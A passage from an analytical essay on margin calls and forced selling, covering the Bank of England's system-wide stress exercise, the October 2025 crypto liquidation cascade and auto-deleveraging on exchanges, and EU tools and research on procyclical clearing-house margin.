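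In the second round, the Bank told firms about the main patterns in their collective first-round answers, such as heavy selling of corporate bonds and overoptimism about repo loans. It also assumed worse credit and repo conditions to reflect those answers, then asked firms whether they would change their plans.

In its final report, the Bank of England (2024) estimates that non-banks would face about £94 billion of margin calls. They would meet most of these calls by pledging securities, many of them gilts, instead of selling assets for cash. LDI funds would ask pension schemes for £16.5 billion of new capital and receive it in time. Non-banks would sell only about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with the £38 billion that LDI funds and pension schemes sold in three weeks in 2022.

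But part of the selling would move to company bonds. Pension schemes would raise cash for their LDI funds partly by selling these bonds or withdrawing from funds that held them, often under standing instructions to sell particular assets at any price. Sell orders for sterling company bonds would total about £7.5 billion, while banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion. The faster transfers that protect gilts can therefore force sales elsewhere. The Bank found no sign that lower bond prices would trigger many further sales, so the problem looked more like a sudden shortage of buyers than a spiral.

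Expectations clashed most clearly over repo loans. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent cash needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have provided it. Banks were willing to renew almost all existing loans but would have granted new ones to fewer than 20% of their non-bank clients in the exercise. They had the money but worried that borrowers might default. If banks refused new loans in a real crisis, funds that had planned to borrow might sell assets instead, and hedge funds that wanted to buy cheap gilts might be unable to finance them.

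Firms also misjudged initial margin, this time by overestimating the increase. The median clearing member's forecast was nine times the clearing house's own. Many members assumed that margin would jump as it had in earlier crises, but the clearing houses' models already included data from 2020 and 2022, so their requirements rose by less than 5%. Once those episodes drop out of the data, margin could start lower and rise much faster, and the same forecasting method could underestimate the increase.

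Firms predicted variation margin much better, because it follows directly from price changes. They also understood arrangements they had agreed in advance, such as how a scheme would respond to a call from its LDI fund. Firms were surprised mainly when a counterparty had discretion or used a model that they could not reproduce.

These results depend on what firms said they would do and on their positions on 31 October 2023. Even in the exercise, another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilt sales would have used up the amount banks were willing to buy without widening their trading margins. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market at the start of the exercise, but by November 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, which would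 more than double the sales in the original scenario.

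## The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Software on crypto exchanges checks every account around the clock and starts to close a position as soon as its collateral falls too low, whereas LDI funds in September 2022 had a few days to collect cash from pension schemes. On Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on China, exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, by the usual count. It was the largest such event on record and the fullest test so far of this kind of automatic margin enforcement.

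### One position from opening to liquidation

Most leveraged crypto trading uses perpetual futures, which track the price of an asset such as bitcoin but never expire. Because no expiry date forces the contract's price to match the asset's, one side regularly pays the other a fee called funding. When the contract trades above the asset's price, buyers pay sellers, which discourages buying until the gap closes. By 6 October buyers were paying nearly 30% a year, up from about 10%, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, so they were evidently willing to pay a lot to bet on higher prices.

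*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of futures, a leverage of 10. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position earlier, at a liquidation price that in this example is 9% below the purchase price. If the sale goes through before the price has fallen 10%, the trader loses most of the deposit and nobody else loses anything. If the price drops so fast that the sale goes through at 12% below the purchase price, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the deposit. Some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125, at which a fall of 0.8% uses up the deposit.

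Exchanges cover such shortfalls from an insurance fund, which they build up partly from the money left over after successful liquidations. If the fund cannot absorb the shortfalls, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging. It closes profitable positions on the other side of the market against the insolvent ones, at a price that leaves no unpaid debt. These profitable positions exist because every perpetual has a buyer and a seller, so one trader's loss is another's gain. The exchange's software chooses which of them to close from a queue, usually ranked by profit and leverage.

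When Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own public blockchain, liquidates a position above $100,000, it first sends only 20% to the order book. If the account needs another liquidation within 30 seconds, the exchange sells the whole position. Once the collateral falls below two thirds of the required minimum, a vault funded by other users can take over the position.

### Thirty minutes of forced selling

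*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) uses Hyperliquid's public records to follow the exchange's forced bitcoin sales minute by minute. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, gave its own times for the events in a statement that Deep News reposted as *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025). *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, by Galaxy, an investment firm with stakes in both exchanges, covers the fall in the price of the tokens that traders used as collateral.

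| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump announces the tariff threat |
| 20:50–21:20 | Hyperliquid sends $644 million of forced bitcoin sales to its order book, 88% of the total for the next 16 hours |
| After 21:18 | Some of Binance's systems briefly fail |
| 21:19 | Forced bitcoin sales on Hyperliquid peak at $641 million in one minute, most of it taken over by the vault |
| 21:20–21:21 | Prices on Binance reach their low |
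| After 21:36 | Three collateral tokens fall far below their usual value on Binance |
| 21:42–21:51 | The dollar token USDe reaches about $0.65 there |

The $19 billion figure comes from the data firm CoinGlass, which also counted 1.6 million liquidated traders, according to The Block's *Hyperliquid founder criticizes CEXs for underreporting liquidation data after market wipeout*. The figure measures the size of the positions, so the traders' losses were much smaller. At an average leverage of 10, for example, traders with $19 billion of positions would have put up less than $2 billion of collateral.

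The count is probably too low. According to Binance's technical guide *Liquidation Order Streams*, its public feed shows only the latest liquidation in each contract per second. If the software closes 50 positions in the same bitcoin contract in one second, the public sees only one. CoinGlass itself said the true total was likely much higher. Jeff Yan, founder of the Binance competitor Hyperliquid, suggested that the feed could miss 99 out of 100 liquidations in some conditions, though that would apply only to the busiest moments.

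Figures by exchange also suggest that liquidations exceeded the reported $19 billion. Galaxy lists $10.1 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.6 billion on Bybit and only $2.3 billion on Binance, a much larger exchange. The value of all open crypto futures fell by $62 billion, or 30%, between 9 October and the end of the next day. Part of that drop reflects lower prices and voluntary sales, but forced sales could still have been far more than $19 billion.

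Counts can also be too high. Garcia Seuma warns that Hyperliquid's records attach the liquidation label to both sides of each trade, so a careless count doubles the total. Binance has stopped publishing its historical liquidation files, as Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), points out, so nobody outside the exchange can easily settle the question.

### The loop gain on one exchange

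Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's records to measure the loop gain for bitcoin during the crash, multiplying the forced sales that each 1% fall triggered by their effect on the price. In the first half hour, a 1% fall sent about $59 million of forced sales to the order book, which lowered the price by about another 0.2%. The gain was 0.195, up from 0.03 the day before. At that level, a 1% fall grows to 1.24%, so most of the decline must have come from outside Hyperliquid's own loop.

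Hyperliquid's vault kept the feedback gain low. It took over 63% of the forced bitcoin sales after 20:50, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. If those positions had gone to the order book with the same price impact, the gain would have been roughly 0.5. The vault played the role that unleveraged buyers play in a share market. How Crypto Works, an online guide, puts the vault's profit at over $40 million, about 10% of its capital, in one day.

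Garcia Seuma also reports a lower estimate of 0.12, based on comparing the forced selling in the first half hour with the total over 16 hours. That method counts all sales in the first half hour as part of the initial shock, although many were surely responses to earlier liquidations, so 0.195 is the better figure.

Neither estimate covers the whole market, as Garcia Seuma acknowledges. Bitcoin trades at nearly the same price on every exchange, so a forced sale on one can trigger liquidations on another. Suppose four exchanges each had a gain of 0.195 and their sales all moved a common price. The combined gain would be 0.78, and a 1% fall would grow to about 4.5%. The true figure depends on how much each exchange's sales moved prices on the others, which the Hyperliquid data cannot show.

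### A dollar token worth 65 cents

USDe is a token designed to trade at one dollar. During the crash it fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed at or near a dollar on most other exchanges, and its issuer, Ethena, continued to redeem it throughout. Two other tokens that Binance accepted as collateral, WBETH and BNSOL, fell 80 to 90% below the value of the ether and solana holdings they represent.

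This mattered because Binance valued the collateral at prices on its own exchange. Suppose the trader in Chitra's example had deposited 1,000 USDe instead of $1,000 in cash. At $0.65 the deposit is worth $650, and a 5.5% fall in the futures position triggers liquidation, instead of a 9% fall. If bitcoin is already down 6%, the software closes the position at once. Selling the USDe to cover the loss then lowers its price on Binance further, which reduces the value of the collateral in every other account that holds it.

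Star Xu, chief executive of the rival exchange OKX, blamed Binance for the wider crash. According to CoinGecko, he argued that a Binance promotion paying 12% a year on USDe had encouraged chains of borrowing that turned a market shock into a systemic failure. Binance rejected this, and the timing supports its position, since prices reached their low about 15 minutes before the severe fall in USDe. Binance also said in a January 2026 report that about 75% of liquidations came before its index prices went wrong (CryptoNewz, 2026). If that is right, the three faulty collateral prices could have caused at most about a quarter of the liquidations, though that is still a lot of forced selling.

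Binance first paid $283 million to users whose collateral had lost its value this way. The payments covered the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight UTC, according to The Block (2025). Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports a further $300 million for liquidated users and $100 million of cheap loans for institutions. Binance described the later measures as a way to restore confidence and did not accept liability for trading losses. Its former chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

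Binance let traders who had bought the cheap tokens keep their profits, whereas the London Metal Exchange had cancelled trades in 2022. Letting traders keep their profits preserves the incentive to buy in the next crash, but only a very profitable exchange could afford it.

### Which price should the software use?

An exchange can protect its users from its own faulty prices by also using prices from other exchanges. Hyperliquid's *Oracle* describes a price feed, updated every three seconds, that takes a weighted median of prices on other exchanges. For bitcoin, Binance's price has a weight of 3 out of 11, so a strange price on Binance alone cannot move the median outside the range of the other exchanges' prices. The law firm Seward & Kissel thinks that Binance's collateral might have fared differently with such an index.

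A median gives little protection when the price falls everywhere. Forced sales on a few large exchanges then lower the reference price within seconds, and the software on another exchange starts liquidating accounts even if nobody there has sold anything.

The alternative is to value a token by what its issuer will pay for it. The lending service Aave had fixed the value of USDe to that of another dollar token, which shielded its borrowers from the dip. Galaxy objects that this only replaces one risk with another. If Ethena had been unable to pay, Aave would have kept lending against tokens worth much less than it assumed. The objection is fair, but a redemption value is more informative than a panic price as long as redemptions work. Before the crash, Binance had been planning to switch to redemption values. Afterwards, it added them to its indices and set a soft price floor for USDe, according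 to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025).

### When auto-deleveraging removes a hedge

Market makers connect the exchanges. A firm might buy $1 million of bitcoin from forced sellers on Binance and sell $1 million of perpetuals on Hyperliquid, which leaves it with no exposure to the price. When bitcoin falls, the short position on Hyperliquid makes a profit, which moves it up the queue for auto-deleveraging. If Hyperliquid closes it, the firm has $1 million of unhedged bitcoin in a crashing market. It can sell the bitcoin or open a new short elsewhere, and either choice passes the selling on to another exchange. A firm that fears this will also buy less from forced sellers.

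Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging, in nearly 35,000 trades over 12 minutes. The extra selling on other exchanges cannot be measured from public data because those exchanges do not publish their customers' accounts.

The withdrawal of market makers is easier to see. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) calculates an effective number of liquidity providers for each token, which is low when a few firms supply most of the orders. This number averaged 8.7 at 18:00 UTC, 5.2 at 20:00 and 2.8 at 21:00. At the low point, 73% of tokens had fewer than three effective providers. Much of the decline came before 20:50, so auto-deleveraging cannot explain all of it.

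Delays also made it harder to move money. Binance admitted that transfers between users' accounts had slowed, which kept some users from adding collateral. Blockchain congestion hindered transfers between exchanges, a problem similar to the order delays that drove away arbitrageurs in 1987.

### Who should lose a winning position?

Chitra argues that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully satisfy three aims at once: keeping the exchange solvent, treating traders fairly and protecting the exchange's future revenue. Taking the largest winners' profits restores solvency fastest, but those traders often pay the most fees. A queue can also wipe out the first trader in line and leave an almost identical one untouched. Chitra finds that only a proportional rule, under which every winner gives up the same share of profit, meets his fairness conditions.

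Chitra estimates that insolvent accounts on Hyperliquid were about $100 million short, and that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to cover this. The $650 million in Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report* corresponds to the traders' account equity. Chitra revised his method after critics pointed out that only profits should count.

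Soon after the crash, Yan had argued that auto-deleveraging earned users hundreds of millions of dollars overall, because it closed profitable short positions at favourable prices. According to Protos, his response to Chitra did not directly address the claim that the method was inefficient. Other evidence partly supports him. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the blockchain records which found that closing the shorts was generally profitable, although results varied with a trader's place in the queue. The two claims are compatible, since Chitra valued the positions at or shortly after closing and Yan judged them after the rebound. But a market maker whose short was closed at a good price could still lose a hedge it needed while prices were falling.

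Campbell and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the exchange's risk of further losses. With a single asset, the best rule cuts the most leveraged positions first, bringing them down to a common leverage. Suppose two traders each have a short position of 100, one with 10 of capital and the other with 25, and the exchange has to close 95. A queue that starts with the first trader would leave that trader with a position of 5 and the second with a position of 100, which is a leverage of 4. The best rule leaves positions of 30 and 75, so both traders have a leverage of 3.

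With several assets, the rule accounts for hedges and usually cuts well-hedged portfolios less, which would help market makers. Hyperliquid instead tended to close accounts completely, with little regard for their leverage. Campbell and colleagues calculate that their rules would have lowered the exchange's expected losses, but their model takes the closing price as given, so it does not show whether a better rule would have made the crash milder.

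### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

Automatic liquidation had already caused trouble for crypto lenders on 12 March 2020. MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, let users deposit ether and create a dollar token called Dai against it. If the ether lost too much value, the software auctioned it for Dai.

The auctions assumed that bidders would compete, but bids had to travel over the same blockchain as everyone else's transactions. The crash in ether that triggered the auctions also congested the network so badly that many bids did not arrive in time. This kept most bidders out, and some of the rest won ether for almost nothing. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2019) puts the cost to MakerDAO at $8 million and says that manipulation of the queue of waiting transactions contributed to it.

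Klages-Mundt and Minca had described a related danger nine months earlier, in the first version of their paper. In their model, speculators borrow by creating a dollar token and selling it. When their collateral loses value, they have to buy the token back to reduce their debt. If many do so at once, the token becomes scarce and rises above a dollar, so each repayment uses up more collateral.

For example, a speculator has ether worth $150 and a debt of 100 tokens, and must keep collateral at 150% of the debt. If the ether falls by 10% to $135, the speculator has to sell $30 of it to buy back 30 tokens. If the token costs $1.05 instead of $1, the speculator has to sell $35 of ether to restore the ratio. Dai rose above a dollar in March 2020, as the model predicts.

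In the model, the speculators' sales do not affect the price of ether, so the spiral works only through the token's price. USDe fell in 2025 instead of rising like the model's token, because traders held it as collateral instead of owing it. A dollar token can therefore amplify a crash by rising when traders owe it or by falling when they hold it as collateral.

### Would a pause have softened the fall?

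Defenders of automatic liquidation can point to the exchanges' quick recovery. Hyperliquid stayed online and had no unpaid debts, and no large exchange failed. Wright describes the day in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* as a stress test that the market broadly passed, though she works for a company that runs exchanges. Rapid liquidation kept losses from growing into debts that nobody could pay.

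But solvency is a weak test of an exchange that may close its customers' winning positions to stay solvent. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* says the rule "strictly ensures that the platform stays solvent", which would be true however far prices fell. Traders bear the cost when they lose their hedges or the exchange sells their positions at the bottom. By Monday morning bitcoin had recovered to about $115,000 from a low of less than $105,000, which suggests that many of Friday's forced sales took place at temporarily low prices.

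Crypto exchanges have no shared trading halts like those in regulated share markets, and a pause on one exchange would have been risky. In Chitra's example, the trader has only $100 left when liquidation starts. If the exchange paused and bitcoin fell by another 5% of its original price elsewhere, the account would end up $400 short. The main exchanges would therefore need to pause together, or traders would need to post much more collateral.

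I think the case for a pause is strongest for Binance's collateral tokens. Their prices on Binance were out of line with prices on other exchanges and with redemption values, so waiting half an hour before liquidating accounts based on those prices would have added little risk. The case is less clear for bitcoin, because the tariff threat was real news and nobody could know at 21:19 that the price would recover.

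### Why little of it reached the banks

The losses stayed mostly within crypto because the traders had posted collateral in advance, much of it in crypto tokens. Once that collateral was gone, the remaining losses fell on insurance funds and on traders with profits, not on banks. Binance used about $188 million from its insurance fund, according to insights4vc's *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*. In the nickel squeeze, by contrast, banks stood between the producers and the exchange and had to pay margin when their clients could not.

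The amounts were also small, since even $19 billion was only about 0.45% of the total value of crypto assets, roughly the same share as in the previous record liquidation in April 2021. According to Ledger Insights, the European Central Bank still considers crypto's links to traditional finance limited but expects them to grow. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues, 2025) identifies dollar tokens and institutional investors' crypto holdings among the main links.

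Perpetual futures on ordinary shares are a newer link between crypto and stock markets. In *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets*, Armani (2026) reports that contracts on the chipmaker SK Hynix kept trading on Hyperliquid in July 2026 while the Seoul exchange had halted trading. If auto-deleveraging closed such contracts, market makers who had hedged them with real shares would have to trade those shares too. Armani finds that order books for these contracts are still thin and that few large institutions trade them yet.

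## Margin rules designed to react more slowly

In March 2020 and again in 2022, clearing houses raised initial margin most steeply when their members and clients had the least cash to spare. Regulators can soften such jumps by keeping margin from falling too low in calm markets, so that it has less far to rise, or by making it rise more gradually. The first approach costs traders money in calm times, and the second leaves the clearing house short of collateral in a crisis.

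### Three tools in EU law

The European Commission mostly chose the first way in December 2012, when it adopted technical standards for clearing houses. Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2016), in *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, quote the relevant rule, Article 28. A clearing house must use at least one of three tools:

- a buffer of at least 25% on top of calculated margin, which the clearing house may let run down temporarily while calculated margin is rising significantly
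- a weight of at least 25% on stressed observations, meaning price moves from a turbulent period, in the data behind the margin model
- a floor, so that margin never falls below the level that ten years of volatility data would give

Suppose a position normally needs margin of 10, and a 5% price fall raises the model's figure by 56%, as in the March 2020 calculation. Without any tool, margin rises from 10 to 15.6. With the buffer, the clearing house already holds 12.5. If it releases the whole buffer, margin rises only 25%, to 15.6.

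With the stressed weight, the clearing house charges a quarter of the margin that data from the turbulent period alone would give, plus three quarters of the model's current figure. If the turbulent period gives a margin of 30, three times the normal level, the clearing house charges 15 before the jump and 19.2 after it.

| Tool | Margin in calm times | Margin after the jump | Rise | Extra cost in calm times |
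|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15.6 | 56% | none |
| 25% buffer, fully released | 12.5 | 15.6 | 25% | 25% |
| 25% stressed weight | 15 | 19.2 | 28% | 50% |
| Floor of 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 30% | 20% |

The floor of 12 is only an illustration. If the past ten years had been calm enough to give a floor below 10, this tool would have no effect.

The stressed weight adds twice as much margin as the buffer in calm times, but it still limits increases after the buffer is used up. If a second 5% move then takes the model's figure to 19.5, margin rises by another 25% under the buffer rule and by 15% under the stressed weight.

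Both tools also reduce forced sales. The leveraged fund in the earlier example had capital of 10 and assets of 100, and had to sell 63 after the 5% fall and the jump in margin. With the buffer, it could hold only 80 at the start and would have to sell 38. With the stressed weight, it could hold 67 and would have to sell 29. At least half of the improvement comes from the fund's smaller position, which also reduces its profits in quiet years.

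### When to release the buffer

The buffer works only if the clearing house releases it at the right moment, which Article 28 does not define. Murphy and colleagues use a ceiling to define it. The clearing house charges 1.25 times the model's figure until that amount reaches the ceiling. After that, it charges the ceiling or the model's figure, whichever is higher.

With a ceiling of 14, the jump to 15.6 uses up the whole buffer. With a ceiling of 20, the clearing house releases none of the buffer, because 1.25 times 15.6 is 19.5, which is below the ceiling. Margin then rises by 7, compared with 5.6 without any buffer. With a ceiling of 11, the clearing house has given up most of the buffer before the jump, and margin rises by 42%.

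*Persistence and Procyclicality in Margin Requirements* (Glasserman and Wu, 2017) calls all three options vague. Glasserman and Wu point out that a clearing house that never let members fall short of the required margin could in theory comply with the first option without adding any buffer. The second option does not specify which observations count as stressed or what a 25% weight on them means.

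That choice matters because a stressed period milder than the current crisis pulls margin down. If the stressed figure is 30 and the model now requires 40, a 25% weight on the stressed figure gives 37.5. Murphy and colleagues suggest varying the weight from 50% in the calmest markets to less than 25% when volatility exceeds that of the stressed period.

### How the tools did in tests

In *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models*, Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2014) proposed two measures for comparing margin models. The first, the peak-to-trough ratio, is the highest margin over the financial cycle divided by the lowest. The second is the largest increase in margin within about 30 days, the period for which banks have to plan their cash needs.

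In their 2016 comparison, Murphy and colleagues simulated 1,000 twelve-year price histories for a portfolio of interest rate, credit and currency derivatives like those between two large dealers. They used the first ten years of each history to set the tools and the last two to test them. A buffer with its ceiling at the 70th percentile of past margin reduced the typical large 30-day increase by 24 percentage points. A buffer with its ceiling above any past margin level did not reduce large increases and still cost more. Even a low floor, at the 10th percentile of past margin, reduced large increases by almost 10 percentage points.

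The buffer did much worse in Murphy and Vause's *A CBA of APC* (2021), which tests the tools on dollar–yen futures with price data from 1984 to October 2020. It raised average margin by almost 25% but did little to reduce large calls, and for a portfolio of three currencies it made them larger. The two results can be reconciled because Murphy and Vause allowed the buffer to be used only on the most extreme 1% of days, so it played no part in most large increases.

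The ten-year floor raised average margin from 2.6% to 2.9% of the contract's value. It narrowed the gap between peak and trough margin but hardly reduced large margin calls, since these usually start when volatility is already normal or slightly high.

The cheapest tool was a higher decay factor, which is not one of the three tools in EU law. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.995, so that the weight on old price moves fades more slowly, cost little and reduced large margin calls by more than any of the EU's tools. But Murphy and Vause accept a model if the frequency of losses exceeding margin matches its target over the whole period. Their test does not check when these losses occur, so a slow model can pass even if most of its shortfalls come in the first weeks of a crisis. In the simulations by Gurrola-Perez and Murphy described earlier, slow models took months to catch up after a jump in volatility.

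### How high would stable margin have to be?

Glasserman and Wu examine how much higher margin would have to be if it never changed. Suppose daily volatility is 1% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth. A margin that covers 99% of price moves each day is 2.3% on calm days and 7% on volatile ones, or 2.8% on average. A constant margin that covers 99% of moves over time must be about 3.85%, or 38% more than that average. Nearly all the losses that exceed it fall on volatile days, when the chance of such a loss is about one in ten.

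In Glasserman and Wu's model, as in many margin models, a large price move raises the next day's volatility. They show that the ratio of constant to average margin grows roughly in line with

p^(−1/κ) / √ln(1/p)

where p is the accepted chance that a loss exceeds the margin. The number κ is low in markets where large moves strongly raise later volatility, and a low κ means that constant margin is expensive. With estimates from market data up to April 2016, they calculate the ratio for one-day price moves:

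| Market | κ | Ratio at 99% coverage | Ratio at 99.5% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 shares | 5.2 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Brent crude oil | 4.6 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| Ten-year dollar interest-rate swap | 3.8 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Dollar against Brazilian real | 2.6 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| North American credit default swap index | 2.4 | 1.48 | 1.73 |

A 25% buffer is about right for shares and oil at 99.5% coverage, but far too small for credit derivatives. Glasserman and Wu recommend setting the buffer separately for each type of asset.

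### The tools in 2020 and 2022

The EU rules were in force during both crises, and by 2016 they also effectively bound American clearing houses that wanted to clear for European firms. Margin still roughly doubled on American share index futures in March 2020 and on Dutch gas futures in early 2022. Even a perfectly timed 25% buffer only reduces a doubling to a 60% rise. These figures show that the tools were too small for shocks of this size, but the tools may still have limited the increases, since nobody knows how far margin would have risen without them.

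In 2022 these rules also addressed only the smaller part of the problem, the rise in initial margin. The hydroelectric producer in the earlier example had to find €275 million, of which €200 million was variation margin. With a 25% buffer, it would have deposited an extra €3.75 million at the start and still faced a call of about €271 million.

### Booms and crashes from a risk limit alone

These tests take prices as given, so they cannot show how a margin rule changes the market itself. Aymanns and Farmer built a simulated market to study this. Its banks estimate volatility from past prices, giving recent prices more weight, and set their target leverage in inverse proportion to that estimate. They borrow to buy when their leverage is below the target and sell when it is above. A trader who does not borrow takes the other side of these trades.

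The simplest version has one bank with fixed capital, one asset and no outside shocks, yet it still produces irregular booms and crashes. After a crash, measured volatility is high and leverage is low. As the crash fades from the average, the bank's leverage limit loosens, so it buys and the price drifts up. Because the price rises smoothly, measured volatility falls further and the limit loosens again. Eventually, when measured risk is at its lowest, a tiny disturbance tightens the limit enough to force sales, and the price collapses.

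The market becomes fragile because leverage is most sensitive to volatility when volatility is low. For example, a bank's leverage limit might be 10 divided by daily volatility in per cent. At 2% volatility, the limit is 5, and a rise of 0.1 percentage points lowers it to 4.8. At 0.5% volatility, the limit is 20, and the same rise lowers it to 16.7, which requires the bank to sell a sixth of its assets.

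In the fuller versions, the price settles at a steady level if banks take little risk for a given volatility, or if the trader who does not borrow is large enough. A longer memory of past prices also helps, but very long memories shrink the stable region again, which Aymanns and Farmer say they do not fully understand. A fixed cap on leverage dampens the cycle if it is low enough to bind. They also modelled a regulator who loosens the risk limit after price falls and tightens it after rises. Moderate adjustments made the swings smaller, but aggressive ones brought the instability back.

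### Why the best rule depends on the market

Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, used a similar model to compare a whole family of rules. One bank has a leverage target, and one fund without debt buys when the asset is cheap. The fund's demand also changes at random, with calm and turbulent spells, and this is the outside source of volatility. The bank's target is

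leverage = α × (σ² + σ₀²)^b

where σ is measured volatility, α sets the overall level of risk, and the small constant σ₀ keeps leverage finite when volatility is near zero. The exponent b sets the type of rule. At −0.5, leverage falls as volatility rises, as under a value-at-risk limit. At zero, leverage is constant. Above zero the rule is countercyclical, so the bank may borrow more when volatility is high.

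A strict enough rule would remove all risk by removing all borrowing, so Aymanns and colleagues held average leverage at 5.8 and looked for the value of b that gave the smallest average loss in the worst periods:

| Size of bank relative to fund | Turbulent spells from outside | Best b |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | Strong | −0.5 |
| 0.10 | Weaker | about −0.2 |
| 0.27 | Weaker | about 0 |

A tiny bank cannot move market prices, so all the volatility it faces comes from outside the bank. Because turbulent periods last for a while, past volatility is a good guide to future losses, and the bank is right to reduce its leverage when volatility rises. A large bank creates much of the volatility it measures. Selling in response adds to the danger it is trying to avoid, so constant leverage is safer.

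Required margin is one divided by leverage, so under the middle rule, with b at −0.2, it grows with volatility to the power of 0.4. A 56% rise in volatility would then raise margin by about 19%, somewhat less than the 25% and 28% for the EU's tools in the first table. This suggests that the EU's tools are sensible for a market with a moderately large leveraged sector, although the model is too simple to determine the right number.

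Countercyclical rules were not the best option in any of the three cases, and the two papers disagree about their effects. In Aymanns and Farmer's paper, such rules raise the level of leverage that the market can sustain. In the later paper, they leave that level unchanged, and prices tend to explode instead of cycling when leverage exceeds it. The danger is that rising prices also create volatility, which under these rules permits more borrowing and more buying. These findings are too uncertain to justify a rule that would lower margin during a crisis.

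The later paper also overstates its resemblance to history. It presents a cycle of 10 to 15 years as arising automatically from plausible settings, but Aymanns and colleagues had chosen some of the settings to produce a cycle of about ten years. The first two cases in their comparison differ in both the bank's size and the outside volatility, so only the step from 0.10 to 0.27 isolates the effect of size.

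The model's most practical result is that the market can bear much more leverage if banks move slowly towards their leverage targets. Slowing only the sales also helps. For margin, this would mean giving traders more days to meet a higher requirement. However, the model does not allow for defaults, and clearing houses worry about a default during those extra days.

### Reform since 2022

European regulators have been addressing the gaps in Article 28. ESMA's *Consultation paper on review of EMIR RTS on APC margin measures* (2022) covers when a clearing house should use up its buffer, how to identify stressed observations, and whether the ten-year window should include periods of stress. ESMA published its final report, *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin*, in July 2023. EMIR 3, the EU's revised clearing law, took effect in December 2024 and requires clearing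 members to explain to clients how margin models behave under stress and to give them simulations.

International standard-setters have also focused on making margin calls more predictable. BIS's *Global standard-setting bodies publish three final reports* (2025) announced the results of work that began after March 2020. The main report, by BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, contains ten proposals for clearing houses and their members, including those on simulation tools and overrides, on which CPMI and IOSCO were still consulting in May 2026. A companion report, BCBS and IOSCO's *Streamlining variation margin processes and initial margin responsiveness of margin models* (2025), covers derivatives that do not go through clearing houses.

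Predictable margin calls are easier for firms to prepare for, but they can be just as large as unpredictable ones. The ten proposals do not limit how much margin may rise. Murphy and colleagues had suggested that regulators might eventually set such a limit and let each clearing house choose its own tool for meeting it. In one of their examples, margin on a clearing house's five riskiest portfolios could rise by no more than 50% in 30 days. The 56% jump would break that limit overnight, while either of the first two EU tools would keep the rise to about half the limit. Such a limit would also avoid the problem of a clearing house having a buffer on paper but releasing it too late.

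### Default risk or liquidity risk

*Procyclicality of CCP margin models*, published by the exchanges' trade body, argues against slowing margin down, on the grounds that margin models have to respond to risk and that the focus on them is misplaced. A clearing house that does not ask for more collateral when the market becomes riskier is underprotected.

If a rule limits each day's increase to 20%, the clearing house holds 12 after the 56% jump, when it needs 15.6. If a member defaults that day and the loss is 15.6, the missing 3.6 comes from the clearing house's own capital and the default fund, to which all members contribute. The surviving members may then have to refill the fund during the crisis. With slow margin, members avoid a certain, moderate call but accept a small chance of a larger one. Margin on privately negotiated derivatives was slow to react in March 2020, and one-day price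 moves exceeded the collateral far more often than in February.

Margin that reacts quickly has a similar weakness, because a margin call protects the clearing house only if the member can pay it. Several members probably could not have paid if the nickel squeeze had continued. Members that can pay may have to sell assets to do so, which worsens the spiral.

Some researchers would let margin fall short in extreme conditions and cover the gap from the default fund. Murphy and Vause tested such a cap on margin. It reduced large margin calls and slightly lowered average margin, but only by moving the most extreme losses to the other members. They cite Raykov, who finds that sharing losses this way can improve trading conditions in some cases and encourage carelessness in others.

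On balance, keeping margin higher in calm times is better than letting it rise slowly in a crisis, because it reduces both risks. But Murphy and Vause note that clearing houses competing for the same product may prefer reactive models, which let them offer low margin through long quiet periods. A clearing house that voluntarily required 25% more margin could lose business to one that did not, so regulators have to set a common minimum.

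### Keeping the reserve as cash

Firms could instead hold more cash themselves. Suppose a trader has futures worth 100 and the price falls by 5%. The trader owes 5 in variation margin, and initial margin rises from 10 to 14.8, which is 15.6% of the remaining 95. The total call is 9.8. With a 25% margin buffer the call is 7.3, because the trader has already deposited the other 2.5. A trader who had kept that 2.5 in the bank could meet the full 9.8 just as well, and could also use the cash for variation margin or for a call from someone else.

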